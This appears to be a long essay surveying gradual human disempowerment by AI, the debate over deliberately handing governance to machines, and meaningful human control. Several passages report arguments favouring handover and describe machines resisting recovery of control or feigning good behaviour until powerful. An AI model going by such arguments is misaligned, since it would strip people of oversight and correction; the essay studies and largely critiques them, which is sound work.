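A firm that delegates alone ends up with 3 − 1 = 2. If all ten delegate, each ends up with 3 − 10 = −7. Yet each firm is better off delegating whatever the others do, because it gains 3 and bears only 1 of the 10 in losses that it causes. If the other nine have delegated, the tenth gets −7 by joining them and −9 by holding out. The machines in this example are perfectly obedient. An honest machine advising one firm on that firm's interests would always recommend delegating.

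A fine of more than 2 for delegating would solve the problem, if someone had the power to impose it. Even without a fine, the firms might hold back from delegating if they face the same choice every year. Suppose they all hold back until one of them delegates, after which they all delegate permanently. The first firm to delegate gains 2 that year and loses 7 in every later year. Delegating first is worthwhile only if the firm values each year's result at less than two-ninths of the previous year's, which would be very short-sighted.

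This works only if the firms can see who has delegated and if the costs fall on them. If the costs fall mostly on workers or on people abroad, the firms have no reason to hold back, and someone else has to impose the fine, as governments do with pollution. The worry about gradual disempowerment is that the public would be losing its power over governments just when it needed them to act. Competition between countries also makes fines harder to impose, because foreign firms may take customers from the firms a government fines.

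### A slow slide or a sudden collapse

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, describes another slow route, but one that ends in collapse. Kasirzadeh contrasts *decisive* risk, in which something like a superintelligence causes a single catastrophe, with *accumulative* risk, in which many smaller harms weaken society over the years until some shock brings it down for good.

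She illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Fabricated videos and personalised propaganda have made it hard to agree on basic facts. Governments watch their citizens closely, and criminals break into household devices and use them to attack power grids. People could probably survive any one of these problems. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents at once. Already unstable markets crash, riots break out among people who no longer trust the news or each other, and governments busy with their own emergencies can't organise a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into wars.

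*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats the two slow routes as one, which begins when AI displaces workers and ends with people unable to afford basic necessities. The routes do share many early steps, but Kasirzadeh's leads to a fragile society, while gradual disempowerment might lead to a very stable one. That stable society could have reliable electricity and factories that run better than ever, with people having almost no say in what the factories produce. Backup generators and better cybersecurity would help against the blackout Kasirzadeh describes but would do little for people whose government no longer needs them.

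Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She answers that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and gives the example of COVID-19, which began in one region and quickly disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows how fast trouble can spread, but economies recovered from it, so it is weak evidence that a modern collapse would be permanent. She also considers the objection that nobody could predict how so many small harms would interact, and replies that this complexity is a reason to monitor them together. Monitoring them together is sensible even if one doubts that they would end in catastrophe.

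### Whether the owners would keep control

*Position* describes all of humanity losing its influence. Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, doubts that the loss would go that far. If people stop earning wages, he says, the income will go to whoever owns the machines, and the owners are human. They could have capable AI systems invest for them, and governments could tax any income that AI systems earned for themselves. He also expects people with money to decide which cultural products succeed, even if machines make all of them. He accepts that most people might lose a great deal of power, but he thinks a small group of owners and officials would keep theirs if alignment works. He guesses that everyone losing power despite good alignment is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

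In *Gradual Disempowerment*, an online discussion of the hypothesis, one critic asks for a story in which every step is plausible and no human ends up in charge. The critic asks why, if everyone were starving while the state built gold statues to AI gods, a politician wouldn't win by promising to stop.

Jan Kulveit answered Davidson in a comment, *Also very rough response*, arguing that owners keep their property only as long as a state enforces their rights, so people without wages would depend on the state much more than they do now. One of his co-authors added that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, while a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. Kulveit also questioned whether money gives people control of culture, because culture shapes what they want to buy. He pointed to anonymous social media accounts, run by people with very little money, that influence what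 Elon Musk thinks. Davidson replied that people would still own the machines that make the culture.

Kulveit uses the English monarchy as an example of how formal power can outlast real influence. In the thirteenth century, the king had a lot of say over customs duties and could spend the proceeds. The tax office that descends from his collectors is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king now has almost no influence over it. The owners of a machine-run company might likewise keep their titles and dividends but lose any real say in what the company does.

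Another commenter objected that kings did not lose their power smoothly and subtly. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I, James II was overthrown, and French revolutionaries executed Louis XVI. Later British kings gave way peacefully partly because they had seen what happened to the others. On this reading, the example better fits the escape argument, with machines seizing a few countries by force and the rest surrendering. But the commenter also noted a second cause that supports Kulveit's argument. Kings and aristocrats read witty commoners such as Voltaire, who argued for limits on their power, and some were sincerely persuaded. Machines that wrote most of what people read might similarly persuade people to give up control. The commenter doubted that they would always succeed, because AI could also easily produce entertaining arguments for the human side.

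The economist Tyler Cowen asked when humans were ever in control. Mowshowitz concedes that no single group steered history, but he says people's choices have shaped most outcomes, even if some people's choices counted more than others'. His reason is that systems that failed people badly enough eventually broke down. He also thinks Cowen is wrong to assume that AI systems will stay under their owners' direction. Machines work faster when they don't have to wait for their owners, he argues, so owners who want results will increasingly let them act on their own.

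Kulveit and his co-authors have shown that owning a system is different from controlling it, but not that every owner will lose control. The few people who own the most powerful machines have strong reasons to keep control of them, and the means to do it. For most other people, this makes less difference than it seems. A resident who has no say over the city's water has lost control of it whether a machine or a billionaire decides. Davidson agrees that markets and culture could concentrate power like this without anyone plotting to seize it. Most people would then have passively given up control, which is already a serious loss.

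### What honest assistants could do

If people drift into dependence because they don't see where it leads, a truthful and very capable assistant could tell them. Davidson expects the leaders of a few countries and AI companies to have such assistants. The leaders would learn that they were about to lose their power, and he thinks they could agree to stop because there are only dozens of them. They would also face the same choice repeatedly, like the ten firms that decide every year.

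A co-author of *Position* replied that leaders may see the danger and accept it anyway. Someone might be happy to be rich and powerful for a hundred years and then let the machine have everything. Each person who accepts such a bargain puts pressure on the others, who need power now to have any later. Even people who all want an agreement may fail to settle how to divide its benefits.

Kulveit asks whom the assistants would serve. If a government's AI serves the state as an institution, officials may end up approving decisions they no longer shape. If it serves the president personally, the country is moving toward dictatorship, and its citizens would fight that. Davidson asks why officials wouldn't see the problem coming and change the AI's goals. Kulveit thinks people at the top of large institutions often serve the institution more than they direct it. A chief executive who slowed the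 company down to keep a personal say might soon lose the job.

People may also not want to hear the warning. In the discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one commenter proposes that an assistant that satisfies unwise preferences will not make anyone wiser, and calls this the "Law of Conservation of Wisdom". A mayor might prefer not to hear that city staff have forgotten how to run the pumps, and an obedient assistant would not mention it. Developers could build an assistant that insists on raising the subject. But an assistant meant to make people wiser is designed to change their minds, and its developers would have to be very sure that they had got the design right.

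Some people would still take good advice from their assistants, though another commenter supposes that only 1% would. Human influence over the future might then fall to a hundredth of what it could have been. That would be an enormous loss, but the 1% would keep their influence and could help others.

Davidson also points out that a slow problem leaves time to respond. People would understand gradual disempowerment much better once it had begun than they do now, and they could put millions of AI systems to work on it, each thinking more than a hundred times as fast as a person. He suspects that moderate misalignment would not last long under those conditions, because AI systems roughly on people's side would help make their successors better aligned. Mowshowitz likes part of this plan. He thinks that once people have an aligned machine smarter than they are, asking it how to stay in charge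 could work. But he wouldn't rely on it, because before asking, people may take steps they can't undo, such as making the most powerful systems available to everyone.

Davidson then tried to build the strongest case against his own view and found it more convincing than he had expected. He imagines about twenty leading AI companies spread across several rival blocs. People who let their machines act freely get ahead, and they adopt beliefs that justify it, such as that the distant future doesn't matter or that machines deserve resources of their own. They choose assistants that play down the long-term downsides. Truthful assistants are still on sale, but most people dismiss what they say as an attack. The minority who worry about this use AI less and start fewer AI companies, so they own a smaller share of the economy every year.

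Everyone in that story has access to the truth. Honest assistants would remove ignorance, one cause of passive ceding, and could help people write and enforce agreements, but they would not change what each of the ten firms gains by delegating. Studies can measure how far people check and question the advice they get from present systems, and a later section covers those studies.

### Whether people would put up with it

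The philosopher Petr Jedlička thinks the slow scenarios leave out most of what societies do when a new technology threatens people. His *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) examines the accounts by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues. Both describe feedback loops, but only ones that make matters worse. He calls for negative feedback as well, which counteracts a change, as a thermostat does when a room gets too warm.

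Jedlička has many historical examples of people resisting machines. English textile workers known as Luddites smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Resistance to AI has already included hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage models by corrupting their training data, and the 2023 strike by Hollywood writers, who demanded rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than farm labourers were. Jedlička expects societies to split between people whose livelihoods depend on AI and people who have lost work or independence to it.

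He also expects countries to handle AI differently. The European Union has stricter rules and stronger protections for workers than the United States, and the Chinese Communist Party can control how AI spreads in ways that neither of them can. These differences make it less likely that people everywhere will gradually give up control.

The "social singularity" of his title is a break in society that people bring about because they expect a technological one. It resembles a bank run, in which customers withdraw their money because they expect a sound bank to fail, and so cause it to fail. But if enough people believe that machines will soon make them powerless, they may stop those machines from being built, which would make the prediction false.

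This is a strong objection to forecasts in which people passively lose their influence. It is weaker against the underlying argument, because Kulveit and colleagues can reply that resistance has usually worked when those in power depended on the people resisting, and AI removes that dependence. The writers' strike mattered to the studios because they needed scripts. Soldiers have sometimes refused to fire on a crowd, and rulers have had to take that into account. A studio that no longer needs writers and a government with automated security forces would have much less to fear. Jedlička himself notes that Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-enhanced security to hold off a revolution, and that the direct effects of the Luddites and the Swing rioters were often short-lived.

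They also reply that a country that kept people in charge might preserve skills and institutions that others could copy later, but it might instead fall behind its rivals and come under pressure to follow them, like the last of the ten firms. The outcome depends on how much advantage delegation brings and whether other countries can use that advantage against that country.

Both sides can be right about different periods. Resistance becomes harder as economies and armies need people less. Jedlička grants that people could lose control permanently even if they resist, and a government that crushes a revolt may become more secure than before.

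### What would make the loss permanent

According to Sienicki and Sienicki, disempowerment is permanent only after important authority passes to machines, people's ability to influence events declines, and then every realistic means of restoring it disappears. Delegation is only the first of these steps. People who have delegated a great deal may still have the right to take decisions back, other systems they could switch to, and institutions able to change the arrangement.

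Dependence on an obedient machine makes regaining control slow and expensive, but it doesn't by itself make it impossible. The city whose operators have all retired has lost control of its water, but it can still hire engineers from elsewhere, draw new maps of the pipes and train a new crew while the machine keeps the pumps running. This might take years and cost a fortune, but if the machine is obedient, it will help, and the city can take back one district at a time. Kaczynski's warning that switching off would be suicide applies to switching everything off at once.

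Something else has to stop people from taking control back. The machine might resist, in which case a slow loss of control ends in an escape. A *Position* author who took part in the discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* said that much of his interest in the subject comes from this connection. He thinks gradual disempowerment makes a takeover more likely, much as a race between AI developers does. A population that has already given machines control of its factories, police and newspapers has little left to defend itself with.

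The loss of control could also last without a takeover by machines. The people who own the machines might block the recovery, and if they no longer need anyone else's work, the rest of humanity may have no way to force them to share power. The loss would then be permanent for most people, though not for the owners. Competition could also keep everyone from turning back, as it does with the ten firms, each of which would like all of them to stop but won't stop alone. And even if people could take control back, they might no longer want it, because machines had shaped their tastes or because the arrangement was comfortable.

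Absolute disempowerment leaves people less able to regain control, because people who can't feed themselves can't retrain as engineers. The argument also needs the most extra premises to establish this form.

Mowshowitz separates the moment when people die from the earlier moment when they lose any way out. People might not notice the earlier moment, since daily life could look the same the day after. Butler similarly argues that people who call it impossible to give up their machines have already lost the choice. A city can at least test whether it still has a way out by running its pumps by hand for a week and seeing whether water still comes out of the taps.

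## The view that people should hand over control on purpose

Some people think humanity should choose to hand control to machines once machines can govern better than people do. The choice would be like that of a city that could still take back its water supply but decides not to.

The idea had appeared in fiction by 1950, when Isaac Asimov published "The Evitable Conflict". In the story, Machines run the world's economy and quietly move their opponents out of positions of influence. One character calls this horrible, and another answers that it may be wonderful, because people will no longer have to fight each other. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026), a long defence of handover, opens with this exchange. Bentham's Bulldog, a pseudonymous utilitarian blogger, wrote it as a visiting scholar at Forethought, a group that researches how advanced AI might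 change the world.

### Why refusing might be wrong

The simplest argument for handing over control is that it would save lives. If a machine treats diseases or prevents disasters better than any person, people die needlessly whenever a person insists on staying in charge. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, saying that once statistics show the cars are safer than human drivers, it is logical for people to drive much less. In *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, a report for the news site Axios, Mills (2026) attributes this reasoning to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, among others. Amodei disputes the report.

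The argument extends from cars to governments only if government is treated as a service too. People want peace, safe streets and working hospitals, and on this view they should care how well someone provides these things, not who provides them. Bentham's Bulldog finds it plausible that voting is valuable only because it leads to good decisions. People already elect representatives instead of settling every question themselves, and nobody thinks voters who know nothing about cancer must have a say in which treatments researchers develop.

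Bentham's Bulldog expects machines to decide better partly because they could be more virtuous. Evolution shaped people without regard to morality, while developers can try to make a machine compassionate and honest. Machines could also be much more intelligent and much faster, which would matter if new technology created threats that no person could respond to in time. Bentham's Bulldog would already prefer the decisions of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to those of most presidents, if Claude were coherent enough to hold the office.

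The argument relies most heavily on the claim that people are probably still making moral mistakes. Nearly every past society practised some form of oppression that now seems appalling, and it would be suspicious if the present one were the first to get everything right. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that people may be making such a mistake about wild animals, whose suffering hardly anyone considers, and might make a worse one about *digital minds* (conscious beings that run on computers), which could eventually far outnumber humans.

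Choosing the wrong answer to some moral questions would also be a disaster. For example, philosophers disagree about what makes one population better than another. Under *totalism*, a population's value is the sum of everyone's welfare, while under *critical-level* theories, an extra life is an improvement only if its welfare exceeds some threshold. Suppose a civilisation can create either 1,000 people with a welfare of 2 each or 100 people with a welfare of 15 each. Under totalism, the larger population is better, by 2,000 to 1,500. Under a critical-level theory with a threshold of 5, the larger population is worth 1,000 × (2 − 5) = −3,000, which is worse than creating nobody, and the smaller one is worth 100 × (15 − 5) = 1,000. A civilisation that filled the galaxy according to the wrong theory could do vast harm.

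Bentham's Bulldog wants to give power to machines that think carefully about ethics and change their minds, rather than to machines that preserve present human values forever. If there are moral truths, the machines should find and follow them. If there are none, they should seek a compromise among the views that people would hold after ideal reflection. For example, if half of people would end up as totalists, totalism would get half the seats in an imaginary parliament of moral theories.

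Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a future run on such a compromise would be less than a tenth as valuable as one run on the correct values, and that a future under human control would probably be less than a tenth as valuable as the compromise. Human control would then achieve less than 1% of the possible value. If these guesses are anywhere near right, almost any risk of handing over control would look acceptable, so that conclusion depends heavily on them.

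### How much to hand over

Bentham's Bulldog defends handover only under certain conditions. Before people give up most important decisions, Bentham's Bulldog wants strong evidence that the machines are not scheming. The machines should also be better than the best humans at philosophy, vastly more intelligent, consistent in what they want, and unwilling to fix their present values permanently. They should first have proved themselves on smaller jobs, such as running a company, and then spent a period advising people on larger ones.

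Several safeguards could limit what people give up. Governments might act on a plan only if the leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all agreed to it, while investigators checked that the models weren't colluding. An early handover could include a legal process, like a constitutional convention, that would let people take power back. Or people could keep the solar system and let the machines decide what to do with the rest of the universe. This resembles the future that Bales describes as disenfranchisement, in which people flourish on Earth but have no say over the galaxy. Bentham's Bulldog thinks most people would care little about losing the galaxy.

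Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, describes a much less restricted handover in his essay "Against Against Handover". In the fifth version he sets out, which he calls "God", people build a godlike AI, satisfy themselves that it is fully aligned, and then ask it to arrange the world as it sees fit. Alexander writes that he would rather let such a machine choose a direction for itself and for humanity. This is hard to argue with if the machine really is fully aligned, because any narrower instruction could only stop it from doing something better. The case for this kind of handover therefore depends on how people would check that the machine is aligned.

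Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, reads Alexander as favouring this fifth version. She criticises what she calls "handoverism" and complains that its supporters rarely explain how it would work in practice. She considers *AI 2040*, a proposal by several prominent members of the AI safety community, the most concrete account so far.

Many people who expect a handover don't welcome it. An employee of a large AI company told Teslo that permanent rule by a machine, which he hoped would be benevolent, was not his preferred outcome. He saw no other option once superintelligence arrived, and he thought it much better than everyone dying. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has called the expectation of a handover "the silent consensus". He told Mills that this expectation is extremely common in AI safety circles, but that only some of the people who share it think a handover would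 be good.

A smaller group goes further and says it would be fine for humanity to disappear if something better replaced it. Teslo treats this as a separate view, because supporters of a handover want people to survive and live well.

### Delegating a task and transferring a government

People can let a machine do a great deal without letting it govern them. In his answer to Axios, Amodei distinguished handing over human free will as a whole from handing over specific tasks that machines can increasingly automate, such as driving, designing cancer drugs and writing software from start to finish, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix) in *Anthropic CEO怒斥“让AI接管人类意志”说法荒谬，顺手讽刺同行全在演戏* (2026).

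A city that lets a machine run its pumps has delegated a task if the council still decides what the pumps are for and can stop using the machine. If the machine also decides how to divide the water among the river, farms and swimming pools, and nobody can overrule it, the city has transferred part of its government. Bentham's Bulldog puts the decisive step at a similar point and argues that even a gradual handover would eventually require people to give AI systems control of the legal system.

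Delegation can also move power from some people to others. *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) considers legislators who use AI mainly to write their party leaders' policies into law. These legislators cede power to the leaders, and the AI only makes this easy. If they used it to hear from more constituents and argue for their own positions, they could gain power.

The comparison with self-driving cars is persuasive when applied to handing over tasks. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, compares its cars' rate of injury crashes with that of human drivers. Suppose human drivers have 100 such crashes over some distance and driverless cars have 20 over the same distance on similar roads. Keeping people at the wheel would then mean 80 more injury crashes. This would be a strong reason to let the machines drive on those roads, because almost everyone agrees that injuries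 are bad, the cars make an enormous number of trips, and a city can ban them if the results get worse.

But the city couldn't work out from those figures how fast the cars should go. A lower speed limit would prevent more injuries but make every journey longer, and banning cars would prevent all the injuries they cause. People have to decide how much they care about safety compared with time, convenience and quiet streets. When a society sets its aims, it is deciding which outcomes to count, so no measure like a crash rate can settle the question. A society also can't try out thousands of futures and keep the best.

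Bentham's Bulldog also compares giving people a veto over a much wiser machine to giving a beginner a veto over the moves of Magnus Carlsen, the chess champion. This comparison has the same problem. The rules of chess determine who has won, so Carlsen and the beginner want the same thing and Carlsen is better at getting it. But citizens who reject a machine's plan might understand it fully and want something else.

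Bentham's Bulldog replies that a sufficiently wise machine would be better than people at choosing aims as well as achieving them. People who only consulted such a machine would ignore its most important advice, because the moral errors that survive longest are the ones people least want to correct. This may well be true, since people who conclude that eating meat is wrong often go on eating it. But then the machine would be most useful where people disagreed with it, which is also where they would have the most trouble telling whether it was wise or mistaken.

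### Checking a machine before trusting it

Teslo first objects that nobody has explained how people could establish that a machine is benevolent. Good behaviour is some evidence, but a machine that wanted power for its own purposes would also have a reason to behave well until it had that power. A record of running companies honestly doesn't rule this out, because a machine running a company has much less to gain from betrayal than one running the world.

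Bentham's Bulldog accepts that handing power to a misaligned machine would be terrible, and suggests two kinds of evidence that a machine is aligned. One is consistently friendly behaviour in important situations where the machine could have misbehaved. The other, if the research becomes good enough, is *interpretability*, which tries to read a model's motives from its internal workings. Bentham's Bulldog adds that within 500 years people will surely either know whether they have solved alignment or be dead. That is a reason to think the problem can be solved eventually, but it doesn't much help someone who has to decide in the next few years.

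Moral wisdom is even harder to test. Bentham's Bulldog proposes asking professional philosophers whether a machine is better than the best humans at philosophy, but acknowledges that ethics doesn't seem as verifiable as many other subjects. Philosophers could recognise a good argument for a conclusion they dislike, but they couldn't easily tell a moral discovery from an error too subtle for any human to have spotted.

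A permanent mistake would be much worse than a temporary one, which seems to favour waiting. But Bentham's Bulldog asks why it should be riskier for a machine to hold power and perhaps return it than for people to hold power and perhaps hand it over. People have also kept harmful institutions going for very long periods.

People who hold power, however, can hand it over later, whatever the machine is like. Once a machine holds power, people can get it back only if the machine cooperates. The machines people most want to remove are the least likely to cooperate, so a right to take back control would work best with a machine that had governed well, which people would have the least need to remove.

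A simple model shows what waiting is worth. Suppose that rule by a good machine is worth 100, rule by a bad one is worth 0, and permanent human rule is worth 40. People can hand over control now, or they can wait ten years, find out which kind of machine they have, and hand over only if it is good. Waiting reduces the value of either outcome by 5, because people die of diseases the machine could have cured. If *p* is the chance that the machine is good, handing over now is worth 100*p* and waiting is worth 95*p* + 35(1 − *p*). The last column of the table includes a 10% chance that waiting ends in a catastrophe worth 0, perhaps because someone else builds a dangerous machine in the meantime.

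| Chance that the machine is good | Hand over now | Wait safely | Wait with a 10% risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95 | 92 | 82.8 |
| 90% | 90 | 89 | 80.1 |
| 80% | 80 | 83 | 74.7 |
| 60% | 60 | 71 | 63.9 |

If waiting is safe, people should hand over control now only if they are more than 87.5% sure of the machine, but about 68% is enough if waiting is risky. The numbers are invented, but they show where the two sides differ. Critics of handover tend to think that people can't yet be sure of any machine and that human rule is worth a lot, while supporters tend to think that human rule is worth little or won't last. If the guess is right that human control would achieve less than 1% of what is possible, waiting would protect almost nothing, and people should hand over even to a machine they seriously doubted. Bentham's Bulldog instead wants to wait for alignment unless the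 alternative is worse.

### Whether anyone has asked the public

Teslo also asks what role the consent of most of humanity would play, and what democracy would mean afterwards. The comparison with electing representatives doesn't answer her, because voters can remove a representative at the next election. Nor does the comparison with children, who Bentham's Bulldog notes may not vote, because they get the vote when they grow up. The philosopher Robert Sparrow also objects that even a benevolent machine would dominate the people it ruled, an argument that a later section examines.

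Bentham's Bulldog replies that if nearly all future minds are digital, keeping control in human hands would leave nearly all of them without power. One way to hand over control would be to give digital minds ordinary political rights and let them outvote people, which Bentham's Bulldog sees as a natural extension of the liberal tradition. Billions of digital beings might benefit for each human who lost influence.

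This is a serious argument if digital minds turn out to be conscious, but nobody knows yet whether they will be. Whoever makes them would also decide how many there are. If every digital mind had a vote, a company could win any election by running enough copies of its own model. Bentham's Bulldog wants governments to control the production of powerful AI as they control nuclear weapons. That would help, but the people who decide which minds may exist would then in effect decide who wins elections.

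In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports a handover. This is one observer's impression of a small community. Williams adds that support is even more common inside AI companies and that the general public strongly opposes the idea. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) mentions recent polls that found substantial public concern about AI and data centres, but people can worry about data centres without having an opinion on whether a benevolent machine should rule.

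The journalist Garrison Lovely thinks the public has already been bypassed. In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (2026), he argues that nobody voted for companies to build machines that replace people, and that nobody would if given the chance. His complaint applies to every company racing to build them, including those whose leaders speak against a handover.

### The dispute of November 2026

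The argument became public on 25 November 2026, when Axios published Mills's report. People familiar with internal discussions at Anthropic had told Mills that some employees expect people to eventually give authority to superintelligent systems, and think people often should if they can do it safely. The report also mentioned a slide, made several years earlier and revealed during litigation, that described Anthropic's vision of a better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

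Mills connected these views to Amodei's own remarks. In February 2026 Amodei said that in life-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In 2024 he imagined AI systems leading research projects and giving orders to human scientists. He also described a possible future economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward. But he also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

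Leaders of rival companies had begun to speak against the idea, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Anthropic's spokesperson replied to Axios that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

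Amodei answered the same day, calling it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. As 凤凰网 reports, he said that his case against autocracy applies word for word to government by AI, and that handing governance to AI is a bad idea. He also accused his rivals of posturing, saying that they talk about human control while selling products that automate tasks just as much as Anthropic's do.

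Readers disagree about whether to believe him. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that his post did not address his earlier remarks. Williams thinks it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover, and finds other Anthropic leaders' statements much more explicit. He had already argued in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) that effective altruism is too open to giving the future to AI. That movement tries to do as much good as possible and has many followers in AI safety. The writer Jack Despain Zhou read Amodei's 2024 essay similarly, describing it in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (Zhou, 2026) as a picture of a future in which loving, paternalistic machines do everything essential.

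By contrast, Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Being Against Handoverism* that the denial is consistent with everything he knows of Amodei's public statements. He dates the slide to 2023 and doubts that the company fully approved it. He also calls the Axios framing uncharitable, because everyone who uses an AI agent lets it make some decisions.

Most of the remarks Mills collected are about delegating particular kinds of work, which fits Amodei's distinction between tasks and government. The remark about distributing resources fits less well, since deciding who gets what is a large part of governing, but Amodei offered it as one possibility. So the public evidence doesn't show that he wants a handover. Despite his denial, Axios could still be right about his employees, who may disagree with him.

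AI research is the hardest case for his distinction. Writing software is a task, but a machine that writes its own successor may affect who is in control later. Amodei recognises this and says that people may need to limit *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He also says it would be unsafe to let Claude build the next frontier model without real human supervision and understanding. Yet Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September 2026, according to The Straits Times.

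### What opponents would do instead

Mowshowitz dislikes the idea of a handover, but he thinks most of its opponents in the industry have no workable alternative. As far as he can tell, every other plan for a world with superintelligence leads to something worse or would not last long. The only exception he knows of is not building superintelligence. He suspects that most leaders of AI companies know a handover is unpopular and a poor solution. In his view, they talk vaguely about democracy and hope that people and wiser machines will work something out together.

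Mowshowitz examines a proposal by Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI who wants people to stay in control. Barak would monitor AI systems and keep aligned ones ahead of misaligned ones, so that the misaligned ones never became powerful enough to endanger the world. But Barak himself says that on the present path this will fail and people will quickly lose control. The proposal would require a limit on how fast AI improves, and Mowshowitz says Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one.

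The instability comes from the same competition that makes each of the ten firms in the earlier example delegate. An OpenAI employee who writes as "roon" made a similar point in a reply that Mowshowitz quotes. He wrote that opposing a handover in principle is easy, but that organisations of every kind have succeeded by giving more of themselves to the technology. Bentham's Bulldog likewise thinks that people will probably lose control of most important decisions in the long run, whatever they want, and that the real choice is what kind of machine will make those decisions.

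This argument is a strong challenge to Wang and Altman, whose companies are trying to build the systems they don't want to put in charge. Wang has even said it is hard to imagine people controlling unrestricted recursive self-improvement. The argument is much weaker as a case for a handover, because someone can agree that human control over a superintelligence would be unstable and conclude that nobody should build one, as Yudkowsky and Soares do.

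The claim that people will lose control whatever they do is also hard to reconcile with the safeguards Bentham's Bulldog proposes. A good handover might need an international project to build the ruling machines, or strict laws about who may build AI, so that no company or government could seize power through a machine of its own. A world that could agree on and enforce those laws might also be able to enforce a limit on how fast AI improves, which Barak's plan lacks.

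## The view that a human must stay in the loop

Many people who oppose handing control to machines would require a person to take part in the machines' decisions. A 1995 European directive already gave people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the legal philosopher John Danaher examines that rule and doubts that it achieves enough.

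### Approving, watching and setting the rules

Danaher borrows three arrangements from the debate about military drones and applies them to ordinary government. For example, a tax office might use an algorithm to find likely evaders. With a human *in* the loop, an audit begins only when an official approves it. With a human *on* the loop, the software starts audits by itself while an official watches and can stop them. With humans *out of* the loop, nobody supervises individual audits, and people only set the rules, such as how large a discrepancy must be to trigger an audit.

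Approving and watching differ most when the official does nothing. If an official who must approve each audit falls asleep, the audits stop, but if the official is only watching, they continue. Requiring approval is therefore safer when a wrong action is worse than a delay, as with most arrests, but more dangerous when delay causes the harm, as when a failing reactor has to shut down within seconds.

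In practice, the line between deciding cases and setting rules is blurry. An official who approves 500 audits with one click is formally in the loop, but has accepted a rule without looking at the cases. Someone who spends months writing the rules may have more influence on what happens than a colleague who approves cases all day.

### Why a person should decide

One reason to involve a person is that designers can't foresee everything. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that written procedures never cover every possibility, so factories rely on their operators to fill the gaps. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) adds that engineers often treat variation in how people work as a fault to remove, even though few of their solutions would work without it.

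The same reasoning applies to decisions about people. Suppose an algorithm stops a man's benefits because he missed three appointments. An official who talks to him may learn that he was in hospital, which nobody had thought to include in the data. But an official who can make exceptions can also make them unfairly. Danaher discusses the legal scholar Tal Zarsky's argument that automation can protect minorities from officials' unconscious bias. He doesn't endorse it, because programmers can build the same bias into the software.

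A second reason is accountability. If a person has to approve a decision, someone can be asked to explain it, and people who expect to be asked have a reason to take care. A later section discusses the harder question of who deserves the blame when things go wrong.

Some people also think it is disrespectful to let a machine decide certain things, however well it decides them. The Holy See, for example, has argued that no machine should control whether a human being lives or dies. Better technology might resolve a worry about mistakes, but it can't resolve this objection. But a person who glances at a file for ten seconds before approving an attack doesn't show its victims much respect either. If respect is the reason for having a person decide, that person has to consider the case carefully.

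### What makes control meaningful

Campaigners against autonomous weapons tried to rule out such empty approvals by demanding "meaningful human control". The phrase became popular with governments, but nobody had worked out in detail what it meant. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) defines it by two necessary conditions.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from a theory of when people are responsible for their own actions and extend it to people who act through machines. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who developed the theory, hold that responsible people act through a process that responds to reasons and is their own. A man with a severe fear of open spaces may see a good reason to run into the street and help someone, but be unable to do it. His own mind keeps him indoors, yet he lacks the kind of control that would make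 him responsible for staying there.

Their first condition, *tracking*, is that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts those reasons depend on. They borrow a test from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who asked what someone would believe if the facts were different. Suppose an army uses a system to find out whether children are present at a target. The system has to be right today, and it would also have to give the right answer if the facts were different.

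A system can pass many ordinary tests while relying on the wrong features. Researchers trained an algorithm to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies, and it seemed to do so very well. But it was detecting snow, because most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow, and it would have classified a husky in snow as a wolf.

The system must also respond if people's reasons change, although these need not be its operator's reasons. For example, a self-driving car can track the traffic laws a society has chosen even when its passenger is in a hurry and wants to break them.

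The second condition is *tracing*. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. That person does not have to act at the last moment. A drunk driver who can no longer control the car is still responsible for a crash, because the crash traces back to an earlier decision to drink.

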